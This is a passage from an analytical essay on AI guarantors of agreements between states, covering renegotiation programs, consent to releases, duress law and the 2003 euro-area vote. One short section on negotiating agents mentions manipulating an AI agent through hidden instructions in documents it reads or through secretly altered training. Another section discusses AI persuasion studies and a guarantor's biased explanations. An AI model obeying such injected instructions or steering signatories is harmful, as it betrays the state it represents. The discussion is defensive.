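| Only when the gauge shows a flood | 0 | 4 |
| Only before troops move | 0 | 4 |
| Any, for a fee of 6.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

The fee deters an ordinary crossing because a waiver would cost North at least 6.5, more than the 6 it gains. The fee still allows the rescue, but uses up most of the benefit. A fee works better in the flood-wall contract, where switching to flat pay would save South 0.94. A fee of 1 is enough to stop that switch, and South can still pay it for a change worth much more.

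The guarantor should not keep the fee, because it would then profit from selling releases.

For the flood-wall contract, a fee is much simpler than a secret coin toss, and it deters parties who don't mind risk. But it works only if the parties cannot later agree to cancel it. When they first make the contract, they would have to give the guarantor the power to refuse such a request. The toss relies on the builder's self-interest instead, so it can work even where the law lets the parties change any term by agreement.

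### Clauses that a later AI model judges

If one party realises it signed a bad agreement and the other refuses to change it, none of these rules helps. Forethought proposes that parties could agree to void their deal if a chosen future AI model finds it was poorly conceived. The model would assess whether a party had seriously misjudged the terms, given what that party could have known at the time.

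That test has to separate a mistake from a bet that turned out badly. In Forethought's example of the United States and China, a state whose chances rise to 99 per cent will regret agreeing to an even split, and it has a strong incentive to call the deal a mistake. A competent judge should reject that argument.

Occasional errors would be tolerable if the original agreement was valuable enough. Suppose the model wrongly voids one sound agreement in twenty, and the stronger state then takes everything it can. With Forethought's figures, the agreement would be worth about as much to each side as a guaranteed 4,100 units, down from 5,000 but still far more than the 100 units that the gamble it replaces is worth.

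The parties would also have to choose the judge before it exists. For a related kind of deal, Forethought suggests that they pick a developer they both roughly trust, fix the wording of the question in advance, and require the model to pass agreed tests of fairness and rigour. This is harder for rival states, since the one that pulls ahead in AI may also control the best models.

Voiding an agreement from the start can also weaken deterrence, because it returns earlier forfeits. A forfeit of 7 would then deter North only if North thought the chance of voiding was below one in seven. The parties could avoid this by ending their duties from the date of the ruling and leaving earlier forfeits in place.

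Forethought accepts that a voluntary clause does little for people who make reckless deals, since they may not ask for one. It suggests making such clauses compulsory for some agreements and limiting what anyone can commit, perhaps to 10 per cent of their eventual share of future resources. Such a limit reduces the harm from a bad agreement even if nobody releases the parties from it.

### Programs that renegotiate

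AI agents could also agree in advance on what to do if bargaining fails. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that each commit a successor to demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either learns what the other has done. These incompatible demands could lead to a conflict that neither wanted.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* proposes a remedy for agents that can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their users. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0.

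Each assistant runs a program with a default choice and a rule for replacing a bad outcome with a better one. The program first checks whether the other assistant's program can also renegotiate, and works out what their two defaults would produce. If both rules lead to the same improvement, the programs adopt it. Otherwise they keep their defaults. Two assistants that each insist on their own user's favourite slot can therefore agree on the third slot instead of missing the meeting.

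The programs may disagree about which improvement to adopt. The paper therefore lets each program accept a set of outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and choose from those that both accept. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without making someone else worse off. Under the paper's assumptions, each user gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome that is worst for that user, which is 1 in the meeting example.

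DiGiovanni describes a version in which agents bargain as they would have anyway, but accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree. In Fearon's example, a real war at even odds is worth 0.4 to each side. A simulated war would be worth 0.5 on average, because it avoids the losses from fighting.

The fallback resembles forgiving a breach, since both let the parties replace a wasteful outcome with one they prefer. It also creates a similar temptation, because an assistant that insists on its own slot never does worse than if it gives way. Without the fallback, an assistant should insist only if the chance that the other will insist is below three-quarters.

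DiGiovanni proposes taking part only with agents whose demands are the same as they would have been if the other side had not taken part. Some researchers favour a stricter test, under which an agent's demands must also match what it would have asked for if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse. DiGiovanni has not settled whether the stricter test is necessary, and says that the paper's method needs reworking because its unconditional fallback invites exploitation.

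A waiver in the border zone fails even the weaker test. North crosses because it expects South to waive the violation, and would have stayed out if South never signed waivers. If the two agree on their programs in advance, South can inspect North's code to see how it would behave if it expected no waiver. After a crossing, South has only North's account of what it would have done. This check requires the agents to verify each other's programs precisely, and DiGiovanni is looking for less demanding methods.

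North and South chose the forfeit to prevent crossings, whereas war after failed bargaining is usually a loss that nobody wanted. A renegotiation program that treated every loss as waste would undo this deterrent. After a crossing, the programs would search for an outcome better for both states than destroying the deposit, and could settle on the same waiver that made crossing profitable.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems might keep their basic commitments separate from the part of the program that renegotiates. An AI guarantor could require that separation and bar the renegotiating part from changing a forfeit. The states' programs could still settle a dispute over where the border runs, but they could not return the deposit of a state that had crossed it.

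## What counts as genuine consent to a release

A rule that lets North and South sign releases before troops move but bars waivers afterwards protects South only if South is free to refuse a release. A valid signature proves only that somebody used South's key, so the guarantor still has to decide whether South consented freely.

For South's consent to be genuine, whoever signs for it should meet four conditions:

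1. They have the authority to give up the right.
2. They know which right they are giving up.
3. They understand the likely effects.
4. Nobody has coerced or deceived them.

A release can meet all four and still be unwise, or unfair to the villagers.

### Authority to sign

Suppose North's soldiers cross at night, and South's local commander signs a waiver to calm things down. The commander has a key for routine messages but no power to give up a forfeit. Under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, South could rely on that limit only if it had told North beforehand. Under the stricter Article 46, a government that breaks its own rules on who may make treaties can escape the treaty only if the rule was fundamentally important and the violation would have been obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith.

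Both articles protect a state that trusted the other's signature. A guarantor could make them easy to apply by keeping a public register of what each key can authorize. The commander might be allowed to admit a rescue party for 48 hours, and the foreign minister to waive a single forfeit. Ending the agreement might require both the president and the speaker of parliament. North could not then claim to have misunderstood the commander's powers.

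A register is less useful after a coup. If officers seize South's ministries overnight and use every key to authorise a release the next morning, the release will look valid. The guarantor would then have to decide who governs South, a more political judgement than either state probably wanted it to make.

### The Older Workers Act as a test of knowledge

American employers often offer departing staff money in return for a promise not to sue. The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 says that employees aged 40 or over can give up an age discrimination claim only if the waiver is "knowing and voluntary", and it spells out what that means. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, lists seven minimum requirements in *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*:

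1. The employee must be able to understand the wording.
2. The waiver must name the age discrimination law.
3. It must advise the employee in writing to consult a lawyer.
4. The employee must have at least 21 days to consider the offer, or 45 if the employer is making it to a group.
5. The employee must have seven days to revoke a signature.
6. The waiver must not cover claims that arise after the signing.
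7. The employee must receive something beyond what the employer already owes.

A waiver that fails any of these requirements is invalid, and the employer cannot repair it by sending the missing information later. In a group dismissal, the employer must also tell employees the job titles and ages of the people it chose to dismiss, and the ages of comparable colleagues it kept. Without those facts, employees could understand the whole waiver and still not know they had a claim.

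A court may refuse to enforce a release that is not clearly worded. In one case the EEOC describes, a release covered age claims, but a related promise not to sue made an exception for them. An employee asked whether he could still sue for age discrimination. His supervisor replied that the wording was "as intended" and that the company's lawyer would not interpret it for him. He signed, took the money and sued, and the court refused to enforce the agreement.

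Pressure is a weaker ground for setting aside a release. Another employee said she had no real choice about signing, because she was her grandchildren's guardian and the family's source of income. The court held that this was not duress. Her financial need, though real, did not by itself invalidate her consent.

Most of these requirements would suit the border zone. A waiver should identify the crossing and the forfeit, and it should not excuse future crossings. South should also receive something that North does not already owe, so a promise to take home soldiers who had no right to be there would not count. South could keep North's payment while it challenged the waiver, as American employees can. If the guarantor then upheld the forfeit, it could deduct the payment from South's share, much as American courts can deduct such a payment from an award.

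Under the EEOC's *Waiver of Rights and Claims Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act* (1998), an employee may sign before the 21-day consideration period ends, but only if the employer has not induced this by fraud, by threatening to withdraw the offer or by giving early signers different terms. A material change to the final offer restarts the 21 days unless both sides agree otherwise, but the parties cannot shorten the seven-day revocation period.

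For a waiver of a past crossing, the guarantor can hold the deposit for those extra days. But if South releases North from a future duty, revoking the release does little good once North's army has moved in, so the release should take effect only after the seven days. Because a flood rescue cannot wait that long, the states could agree in advance on a short permission for unarmed boats, which would take effect at once and end automatically.

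### Mistakes and bad forecasts

South may read a release carefully and still misunderstand its effects. Suppose South waives a forfeit because it believes a North patrol got lost, and records later show North planned the crossing. Under Article 48 of the Vienna Convention, a state may escape a treaty if it was wrong about a fact that it assumed to exist at the time and that formed an essential basis of its consent. It cannot do so if it contributed to the error or had reason to suspect it. If North invented the story about the patrol, South can also rely on Article 49, which covers fraud.

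But suppose South ends the whole agreement because it expects North to remain weak, and five years later North is strong. South was wrong about the future, so Article 48 does not help it. A guarantor should likewise treat the release as valid. If every bad forecast invalidated a release, neither state could rely on one, and each would have an incentive to claim it had misunderstood.

The guarantor can still check that South has thought about the future. It could ask the official who signs to describe, without help, what South would lose if North sent troops the following week. An official who believes the forfeit would still apply has not understood the release.

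### Alaska Packers and hold-up

Hold-up, which was common in the Latin American concessions, is hard to tell apart from honest adjustment. The classic American case is *Alaska Packers' Ass'n v. Domenico*, a 1902 decision by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. In the spring of 1900, a group of men agreed in San Francisco to sail to Pyramid Harbor, Alaska, and fish for a company that had about $150,000 invested in a salmon cannery there. The company promised each man $50 or $60 for the season, depending on which papers he had signed, plus two cents for every red salmon he helped catch.

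On 19 May the men stopped work and demanded $100 each. The season was short and just beginning, and the company could not find replacements in such a remote place. After several days the superintendent had his clerk copy out the contracts with the new figure, although he testified that he had told the men he had no power to change their terms. When the men returned to San Francisco, the company refused to pay the increase.

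The trial court sided with the men, reasoning that they probably could not have paid damages for stopping work and that the new contract had benefited everyone by keeping the cannery open. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the men had promised nothing beyond the work they already owed, so the company had received no consideration (something of value given in exchange for a promise). The court also held that the company had not voluntarily waived the breach, because the company itself did not learn of it until the expedition came home.

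The consideration rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't distinguish requests made out of greed from those made out of hardship. Later courts relaxed it. In *Angel v. Murray* (1974), a refuse collector in Newport, Rhode Island, had agreed to collect the city's waste for $137,000 a year and asked for another $10,000 a year when his costs rose. The court upheld the increase because it was fair given circumstances neither side had anticipated.

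Courts that apply the doctrine of economic duress look mainly at the party that gave in, and ask whether a wrongful threat by the other side left that party no reasonable alternative. The Alaskan company would easily meet this test for duress, since it had no other crew and little prospect of collecting damages.

### When protecting the victim hurts it

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, argue that this test harms the people it is meant to protect. A party gives in to a threat only if it has no better alternative, so if the lack of an alternative makes a change unenforceable, almost no change made under threat will be enforceable. They think courts should instead ask whether the threat was credible, meaning that the party who made it would really have preferred to break the contract.

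Suppose a boatyard has agreed to build South a rescue boat for 10. The boat is worth 20 to South. The yard expected to spend 8 on it, but the price of steel rises and the cost is now 14. Performing would lose the yard 4. If it walks away, it is so close to bankruptcy that it would lose only 2 in damages, and South would recover only those 2. In general, the threat to walk away is credible if

cost − price > what a breach would cost the yard

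The yard would lose 4 by building the boat at the original price but only 2 by breaching, so it will walk away unless South pays at least 12. South gains 2 from a breach, so it will pay up to 18. If they settle on 12, South gains 8. But if a court would later strike out the increase, the yard has no reason to accept South's promise and will not build the boat. South then gains 2 instead of 8, so the court's protection against paying an extra 2 leaves South 6 worse off.

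If the yard's costs had stayed at 8, the threat would have been a bluff. South would refuse to pay more if it knew this, but it may be unable to see the yard's accounts, so Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar want courts to check afterwards whether the threat was real. A bluffing yard then has no reason to ask for more, because the court would cancel the increase. The check need not be perfect. If a court fails to recognise one real cost increase in five, the yard will ask for at least 2.5 extra instead of 2 to cover that risk, and the boat still gets built. Upholding an increase won by a bluff does more damage, because it encourages yards to bluff.

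Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar apply the argument to a supplier of brake parts that was losing money and twice demanded a 30 per cent price rise. Its customer agreed because a gap in supply could have stopped car production, then refused to pay. The court focused on the customer's lack of alternatives. Yet the supplier's board had already decided to close the business, which did close after the contract ended. Without the increase, the customer would probably have had no parts.

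The Alaskan case is harder to judge by this test. On the usual account, the men were bluffing, since leaving would have cost them the season's pay. They said they wanted more money because the company's nets were defective, but the trial court rejected this claim on disputed evidence. If the nets were bad, the men would have earned less from the fish and been more likely to leave.

A party can also make its own threat credible. The yard might let its costs rise or take on debt so that it could not pay damages. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that this weakens their case and suggest that courts refuse to enforce changes based on avoidable costs. Courts could also cap the new price at the minimum the yard needs, which is 12 here.

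### A guarantor that makes performance certain

The argument depends on remedies being weak. If the guarantor holds a deposit of 10 from the yard and will pay it to South after a breach, South gains 10 whether or not the boat arrives, so it has no reason to pay more for the boat. The yard would rather lose 4 by building the boat than 10 by walking away, so its threat to breach is no longer credible. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar likewise note that a buyer with perfect court remedies would never give in to a threat of breach.

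A guarantor that holds large enough deposits would therefore seldom need to investigate this kind of duress. If South agreed to a higher price anyway, the guarantor should ask why. South might want to keep a useful supplier in business, or somebody might be threatening it with something outside the contract.

The deposit has to go to South for this to work. If the guarantor destroys it, the yard still has a reason to perform, but South gets nothing from a breach. If South cannot see the yard's costs, it may then pay more to be safe. Even with a deposit, if the yard's costs rise to 25, it will lose 15 by building the boat and prefer to forfeit the 10. That outcome is acceptable, because the boat is worth only 20, less than it would cost to build.

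Perfect enforcement removes the threat of breach, which some parties want to keep. Choi and Triantis argue that commercial parties sometimes set damages too low to compensate the victim fully, so that a credible threat of breach will lead both sides to renegotiate later. Parties who want that flexibility should give the guarantor smaller deposits and expect to need a test for hold-up.

### A waiver signed while troops are massing

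Unlike a boatyard hit by rising steel costs, a state that masses troops creates the danger it offers to remove. Suppose North puts an army on the border and tells South to release it from the border agreement or face a wider war. If South grants the release, North would occupy the strip, gaining 6 while South loses 8. In a wider war, South would lose 50 and North would gain 1, even after its forfeit. Once the army is in place, the threat is credible, because North would get 1 from the war and 0 from going home.

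If the guarantor refuses to recognise the release at this stage, North attacks and South loses 50 instead of 8. This is the harm that Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar warn about. But suppose North also loses 3 by moving its army to the border. If it knows in advance that the guarantor will reject any release North extracts, it expects to gain only 1 from the war, less than the 3 it loses by mobilising, so it stays at home. If the guarantor accepts such releases, North gains 6 and loses the same 3, so it mobilises.

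Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004) allow for this possibility in *Credible Coercion*, arguing that relief can help a coerced party if the threat was not credible or if the law can deter threats. Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015) go further in *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress*, arguing that a party should be able to void a commitment that the other side extracted by investing solely to transfer wealth to itself. An army that North sends to the border only to obtain a release fits that description well.

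The case for refusing the release is weaker if North would have mobilised anyway. If mobilising lowers North's payoff by less than 1, or if North needs the army there for a dispute with a third country, refusal deters nothing and takes away South's least harmful way to avoid a war. The guarantor will rarely know which case it faces. On balance, it should probably have a fixed rule against releases signed under a threat of force, because deciding case by case would give North a reason to make its threats look sincere.

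Letting South sign now and cancel later would not solve the problem, because North would know the signature was worthless and would have no reason to hold back. A seven-day cooling-off period would also fail if North's army were still there on the eighth day. The guarantor could instead start the period once North's troops had returned to their usual bases. This would give South time to reconsider in safety, provided North could not bring them back quickly.

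### What treaty law does about defective consent

The Vienna Convention deals with these defects in seven articles. A mutual release between states is itself an agreement, so a guarantor can use the articles as a ready-made list. The last column of the table follows Article 45, under which a state that learns the facts and then accepts the treaty, in words or by conduct, loses some objections but not others.

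| Article | Defect | Example in the border zone | Can South lose the objection by accepting the release later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | Obvious violation of a fundamental domestic rule | South's president signs without a vote that everyone knows the constitution requires | Yes |
| 47 | A representative exceeds a limit that the other side knew about | The commander waives a forfeit | Yes |
| 48 | Error about an essential fact | Both states believe that the patrol was lost | Yes |
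| 49 | Fraud | North forges the patrol's records | Yes |
| 50 | Corruption of a representative | North bribes South's negotiator | Yes |
| 51 | Coercion of a representative | North threatens the negotiator's family | No |
| 52 | Unlawful threat or use of force against the state | North masses troops and demands a signature | No |

The difference in the last column makes sense because a state that has discovered a fraud can decide freely whether to live with the result, while a state that is still afraid may accept a coerced treaty out of the same fear that made it sign. Article 52 covers only force, so it would not help South if North threatened to close its markets, and the guarantor would need its own rule for such threats.

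States can also give up a claim without making a treaty. Under Article 45 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), an injured state loses its claim if it has "validly waived" it, or if its conduct shows that it accepted that the claim had lapsed. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a statement or conduct counts as a waiver only if it is unequivocal. The International Court of Justice applied a similar standard in 1992, when it rejected Australia's argument that Nauru had given up its claims over land damaged by phosphate mining. The court found no clear and unequivocal waiver.

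Requiring a signed waiver matters more when the guarantor can read every speech and message. If South's foreign minister tells a newspaper that the crossing is "behind us", the guarantor might conclude with some confidence that South has forgiven the crossing, but it should still wait for the waiver. Otherwise officials would have to watch every conciliatory word, and diplomacy after a crisis would be harder.

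### Consent through an AI agent

South may leave the negotiation to an AI agent, which could exchange thousands of offers with North's agent in a minute and sign a release before any official had read it. Whether South has consented depends first on what it authorised the agent to do. The register of keys can also record that authority. South might let its agent waive small forfeits for lost patrols but reserve the power to end the agreement for its president.

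An agent can be manipulated into granting a release that falls within its mandate. North could hide instructions in a document that South's agent reads, which would resemble fraud, or secretly alter the agent's training, which would be closer to bribing an envoy. The guarantor should treat a release obtained in either way as invalid. By contrast, a state usually has to accept the result when its negotiator, human or artificial, simply bargains badly. Some models in the contract experiments did so, giving away too much without anyone tricking them.

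That answer is harder to defend when the gap in ability is very large. A much stronger agent might find arguments that reliably persuade a weaker one without lying. South's agent can also have a conflict of interest if both agents run on a model that a company in North controls, much like a lawyer who represents both sides. The guarantor could require each state to disclose which model it used and who could change that model.

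For important releases, a human official should confirm what the agent has negotiated. The waiting period should start with the final text, as it does under the Older Workers Act, so that the official has time to notice any last-minute change by the agents. Confirmation is a weak safeguard if the official approves a hundred releases a day or relies on the same agent to explain them.

### How far AI systems can change people's minds

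Officials who confirm a release may get much of their information from AI systems, and those systems can change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Using a larger model or personalising the arguments made less difference. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

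*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found a larger role for personal information. In debates with 900 participants, GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested AI conversations about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences between candidates more than video advertisements usually do.

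These experiments measured the opinions of ordinary people, who had little to lose by changing their minds. A foreign minister with expert advisers and a forfeit at stake may be harder to persuade. But the models in these studies are far less capable than the best ones of late 2026, and a minister might consult the same system every day for years. None of the three studies tested whether an AI system could persuade someone to sign away a right.

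### Whether the guarantor's advice could taint consent

The guarantor knows the agreement and has no stake in the border, so it seems a natural adviser for South. But if it explains a release and then certifies that South understood it, it is judging its own explanation. That explanation might favour signing without containing anything false. For example, it could describe in detail the money South would receive and mention the loss of deterrence in one line. The guarantor might do this unintentionally if its training had led it to prefer agreement to conflict.

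American rules have two useful safeguards: the EEOC requires a waiver to describe its advantages and disadvantages "without either exaggerating the benefits or minimizing the limitations", and the law requires the employer to advise the employee to consult their own lawyer. A guarantor could likewise limit itself to a standard explanation that both states had approved before any dispute arose. It would fill in the facts, give both sides the same text and record every question it answered. South would get advice on whether to sign from someone else, preferably not another copy of the guarantor's model.

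The states could also test the guarantor's explanation of a proposed release. They might show the release to several hundred volunteers, giving each one an explanation written by the guarantor, a supporter of the release or an opponent. Suppose 70 per cent would sign after reading the supporter's version, 30 per cent after the opponent's and 68 per cent after the guarantor's. The guarantor's version might still be fair, since the release could be a good one. But if its readers were nearly always as willing to sign as the supporter's readers, even when the states had designed the release to be bad for South, the guarantor would be persuading them.

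Someone has to bear the risk when the evidence of consent is unclear. Under the Older Workers Act, whoever relies on a waiver must prove that it was knowing and voluntary. Under the same rule in the border zone, North would have to prove this about South's waiver, and the guarantor would keep North's deposit until North did so. If South complained about the guarantor's own advice, the guarantor's certificate alone would not be enough proof. The states would need a separate body, perhaps a panel of human judges from both countries, to hear that complaint.

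## Whose consent a release needs

Even if North and South both sign a release freely and with full understanding, most of the loss can fall on people who did not sign it. Mill defended mutual release only for engagements that concern no third party. The villagers in the border zone are the most obvious third parties here, but the two states' citizens, people not yet born and the other members of a larger treaty can also lose.

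Suppose the two governments want to turn the empty strip into an artillery range. Each would gain 3 and the villagers would lose 10. If only the governments' consent counts, they will sign, even though the losses exceed the gains by 4. If the villagers hold a claim, the governments would have to pay them at least 10 to give it up, so they would drop the plan. A smaller range could still go ahead if it gave the governments the same total gain of 6 and the villagers lost only 4, because the governments could pay the villagers 4 and keep 2.

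### When a beneficiary's right becomes fixed

American courts let an outsider enforce a contract made for the outsider's benefit, but they disagree about when the parties lose the power to cancel that benefit. The Illinois Supreme Court faced this question in *Olson v. Etheridge* (1997). Four people had sold a tractor dealership for $350,000, payable in instalments. One of the buyers, Etheridge, later sold half his shares to Engelhaupt, who promised to pay half of Etheridge's debt directly into the sellers' bank account. In 1986 Etheridge told Engelhaupt to pay a different creditor instead. That creditor accepted $83,385 as full payment, and the sellers sued Engelhaupt for the money he had promised to send them.

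Under the rule Illinois had followed since 1884, the sellers' right became fixed as soon as Engelhaupt made his promise, and nobody could cancel it without their agreement. The lower courts therefore awarded them about $181,000. The Illinois Supreme Court overturned the award and adopted section 311 of the Restatement, which most states follow. Unless the contract makes the benefit irrevocable, the parties can change or cancel it until the beneficiary, without having heard of the change, does one of three things:

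1. makes a significant change in their own position because they reasonably relied on the promise;
2. sues to enforce the promise;
3. accepts the promise at the request of one of the parties.

The court reasoned that people should be free to rewrite their own contract if doing so doesn't harm an outsider who gave nothing for the benefit. Some states still disagree. In *Biggins v. Shore* (1989), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court kept the older rule for gifts, reasoning that dropping it would be unjust.

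Under section 311, a villager who builds a house in the zone because the treaty keeps soldiers out would probably gain a fixed right. Her neighbour, who has always lived in the zone and just stayed there, might not, although he would lose just as much. The rule also rewards governments that act before anyone has built anything and never ask the villagers whether they accept the protection.

A guarantor could apply parts of this rule mechanically, for example by keeping a register of villagers who have accepted the treaty's protection and recording when it told them about a proposed release. Deciding whether someone reasonably relied on the treaty takes judgement. The two states could avoid most of these disputes by naming the beneficiaries in the treaty and saying when their rights become fixed. Whether to give the villagers a right at all is a political decision that the guarantor should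 leave to the states.

### Rights that belong to other states

Under Article 36 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the parties to a treaty can give a right to an outside state, a group of states or all states, and acceptance is presumed. Under Article 37, the parties cannot revoke that right without the outside state's consent if they intended to require that consent.

Suppose a third state, East, is allowed to send lorries along a road through the border zone. If the treaty requires East's agreement to any change, the guarantor needs signatures from North, South and East. If the treaty doesn't specify whether East must agree, somebody has to establish what North and South intended. East's spending on lorries does not settle that question, though it might under section 311. Article 36 gives the villagers no rights because it covers only states.

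Two great powers could agree to avoid some dangerous use of AI and give every state an irrevocable right to hold them to the agreement. They would then need the consent of nearly 200 states to drop it. States can also come to owe a duty to everyone without a clause granting such a right. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties recognises that a treaty rule may become binding on outside states as custom, and a customary duty, like a peremptory norm, survives the end of the treaty.

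Some duties, such as the duty not to commit genocide, are owed to the international community as a whole. Article 48 of the United Nations' draft articles on state responsibility lets any state demand that another stop breaching such a duty. If South waives its own claim, other states keep theirs. A guarantor could apply this rule to a list of duties that the states had drawn up. It should not decide by itself that a new duty about AI belongs on the list, because that would impose law on states that never accepted it.

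### Citizens, shareholders and people not yet born

A government represents its citizens, so its signature normally binds them even if most of them object. But a government can have reasons of its own to give up a claim. *What remains of the stability pact and what next* (2005), an essay on the European Union's budget rules, surveys explanations for why governments borrow more than their voters' interests justify. One is that a government likely to lose the next election can borrow for spending it favours and leave the cost to its successor. This bias towards borrowing grows as defeat becomes more likely and as the parties disagree more about what to spend money on.

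A government that expects to lose office may sell a release for less than the state will lose by it. Suppose South's government has a 70 per cent chance of losing office and cares only about costs that fall while it governs. It will count a future loss of 10 as 3, and so would sell North a release for 4. The guarantor could delay any major release until after the next election, or require the opposition leader's signature too. Company managers can be similarly tempted to drop a costly promise if doing so would raise this year's bonuses and leave shareholders with the consequences. A guarantor can easily check whether shareholders have voted on the release. The company or the state should decide, when it signs the commitment, which decisions need a vote and who can vote.

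*What remains of the stability pact and what next* also explains why a country might want an outside enforcer even if its borrowing harmed nobody abroad. In a parliamentary system, the legislature that should restrain the government is hard to separate from it. An outside enforcer can therefore protect citizens from their own rulers, but the protection is weak if those rulers and their counterparts abroad can agree to end it.

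Nobody can ask people who are not yet born whether they consent to a release. A generation that cares nothing for later ones can sign away their protection, just as it can leave them debts to pay. The states could appoint a guardian with the power to object on behalf of future people, but somebody alive today would have to choose the guardian, who would have to guess what future people will want. Future people may also suffer if the guardian insists on keeping a harmful agreement.

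A guarantor could more easily apply a rule that releases lapse after, say, ten years unless the parties renew them. A later generation would then get the old terms back by default. This helps if the release lets soldiers enter a strip of land, since they can leave again, but not if it lets someone permanently contaminate the land or build an AI system that nobody can control afterwards.

### When only some members want a change

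Suppose a third state, West, joins the border agreement. North and South want to admit each other's police to their part of the strip, but West does not want to take part. Under Article 41 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, two members may change a treaty between themselves if the treaty allows it. If the treaty neither allows nor prohibits the change, they may still make it as long as it does not affect the other members' rights or duties or alter a term that the treaty as a whole depends on. In either case, they must normally tell the other members first.

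Allowing police patrols might pass this test, but admitting troops would not if West relies on the whole strip being empty. A guarantor can check that West received notice, but deciding which terms the treaty depends on requires judging the treaty's purpose. The three states would do better to list the terms that any two of them may change.

Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives each state in a treaty the right to take part in negotiating a change meant to apply to all of them. The amended treaty does not bind a state that refuses it, so the old and new terms can be in force at the same time. This works for separate dealings between pairs of states, but works badly where each state's conduct affects all the others, as in a shared currency.

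### How finance ministers forgave France and Germany

Countries in the euro area share the effects of one another's borrowing, so they promised to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP except in unusual circumstances. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which Germany had pressed for, set out a timetable for dealing with breaches. The European Commission, the Union's executive, investigates and recommends each step, and the Council of finance ministers votes on it. Under the original pact, a country that ignored the Council's recommendations would receive a formal notice. If it ignored that too, the Council could require an interest-free deposit of up to 0.5 per cent of GDP a year. After two years the deposit would become a fine, which the euro members without excessive deficits would share.

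In 2003 the ministers found first Germany and then France in breach. Haan, Berger and Jansen put that year's deficits at 3.9 per cent of GDP for Germany and 4.1 per cent for France. In the autumn the Commission proposed giving both countries an extra year, until 2005, but also serving them with the formal notice required before any sanctions. *A pact for stability and growth* (Barysch, 2003), a policy brief published that October, forecast that ministers would not vote for sanctions while most of the larger euro countries were in breach.

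The ministers voted on 25 November. Each notice needed two-thirds of the weighted votes of the euro members other than the accused country, and both failed. The ministers then adopted "conclusions" that suspended the two procedures as long as France and Germany kept certain promises. They set the same deadline as the Commission but asked for slightly smaller budget cuts in 2004, of 0.8 per cent of GDP instead of 1 per cent for France and 0.6 per cent instead of 0.8 per cent for Germany. The main dispute was over whether the two countries should move a step closer to a penalty.

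France and Germany could each vote on the other's case but not on their own. Scoop's *The EU Stability and Growth Pact* reproduces part of a cable from American diplomats in Frankfurt that records how each country voted. Germany, France and Italy had ten votes each, and smaller countries had fewer, down to two for Luxembourg. The table applies those weights to the recorded votes, first under the actual rule and then under two stricter ones.

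| Countries barred from voting | Votes needed | For a notice | For suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the accused country (the actual rule) | 40 of 60 | 30 | 40 |
| France and Germany | 34 of 50 | 30 | 30 |
| France, Germany and Portugal | 30 of 45 | 30 | 25 |

The suspension passed with exactly the votes it needed, and it would have failed if France and Germany had been barred from voting on each other's cases. Portugal was also under a deficit procedure at the time. If the rules had barred all three countries from voting, and the others had voted as they did, France and Germany would have received their notices.

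### Forgiving others in order to be forgiven

Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, blamed the failed vote on mutual support between the countries already in trouble and those that expected to be. The American diplomats gave the same explanation for Italy's vote. Italy's finance minister had defended the pact's targets a few weeks earlier, but his government knew it might well be in Germany's position the next year.

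A member that may need forgiveness later has a reason to grant it now if

chance of needing it × increase in the chance of getting it × penalty > loss from letting today's breach go

When the penalty is 7, a member with an even chance of breaching later expects to save 1.4 (7 × 0.5 × 0.4) if voting to forgive a breach today makes its own forgiveness 40 percentage points more likely. It will therefore forgive a breach that harms it by only 1, even without a corrupt bargain. A member that never expects to breach saves nothing by forgiving, so it votes to enforce.

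The later record fits this account fairly well. Ministers opened procedures against Italy and Portugal in 2005, and revised figures showed that Greece, which backed the suspension, had been over the limit for years. On another occasion, The Independent reported, France and Germany sided with Britain when Spain, Denmark and Belgium voted to censure its planned deficit.

But self-interest does not explain every vote. The Netherlands opposed the suspension and itself ended 2003 with a deficit of 3.2 per cent, which it brought back under the limit within a year. Greece and Belgium voted for the notices before they voted for the suspension. German officials also argued on the merits that their government had carried out the measures the ministers asked for, and that a weak economy had undone the effect.

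The countries that relied on the others to keep the rules lost out. According to the Mail & Guardian, the Dutch finance minister, Gerrit Zalm, complained of France and Germany, "They are shifting part of the burden of their excessive deficits to our economy." The Netherlands would have received a share of any fine, as long as its own deficit was not excessive, but it could not stop the others from forgiving the breach.

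A guarantor could limit this kind of mutual forgiveness by barring members with an open breach from voting on another member's. This rule is easy to apply, though it would not have excluded Italy in 2003. A secret ballot would make it harder to return favours, but members could still vote for leniency to set a precedent, and citizens could no longer see how their ministers voted.

### What the Court annulled, and what the ministers then rewrote

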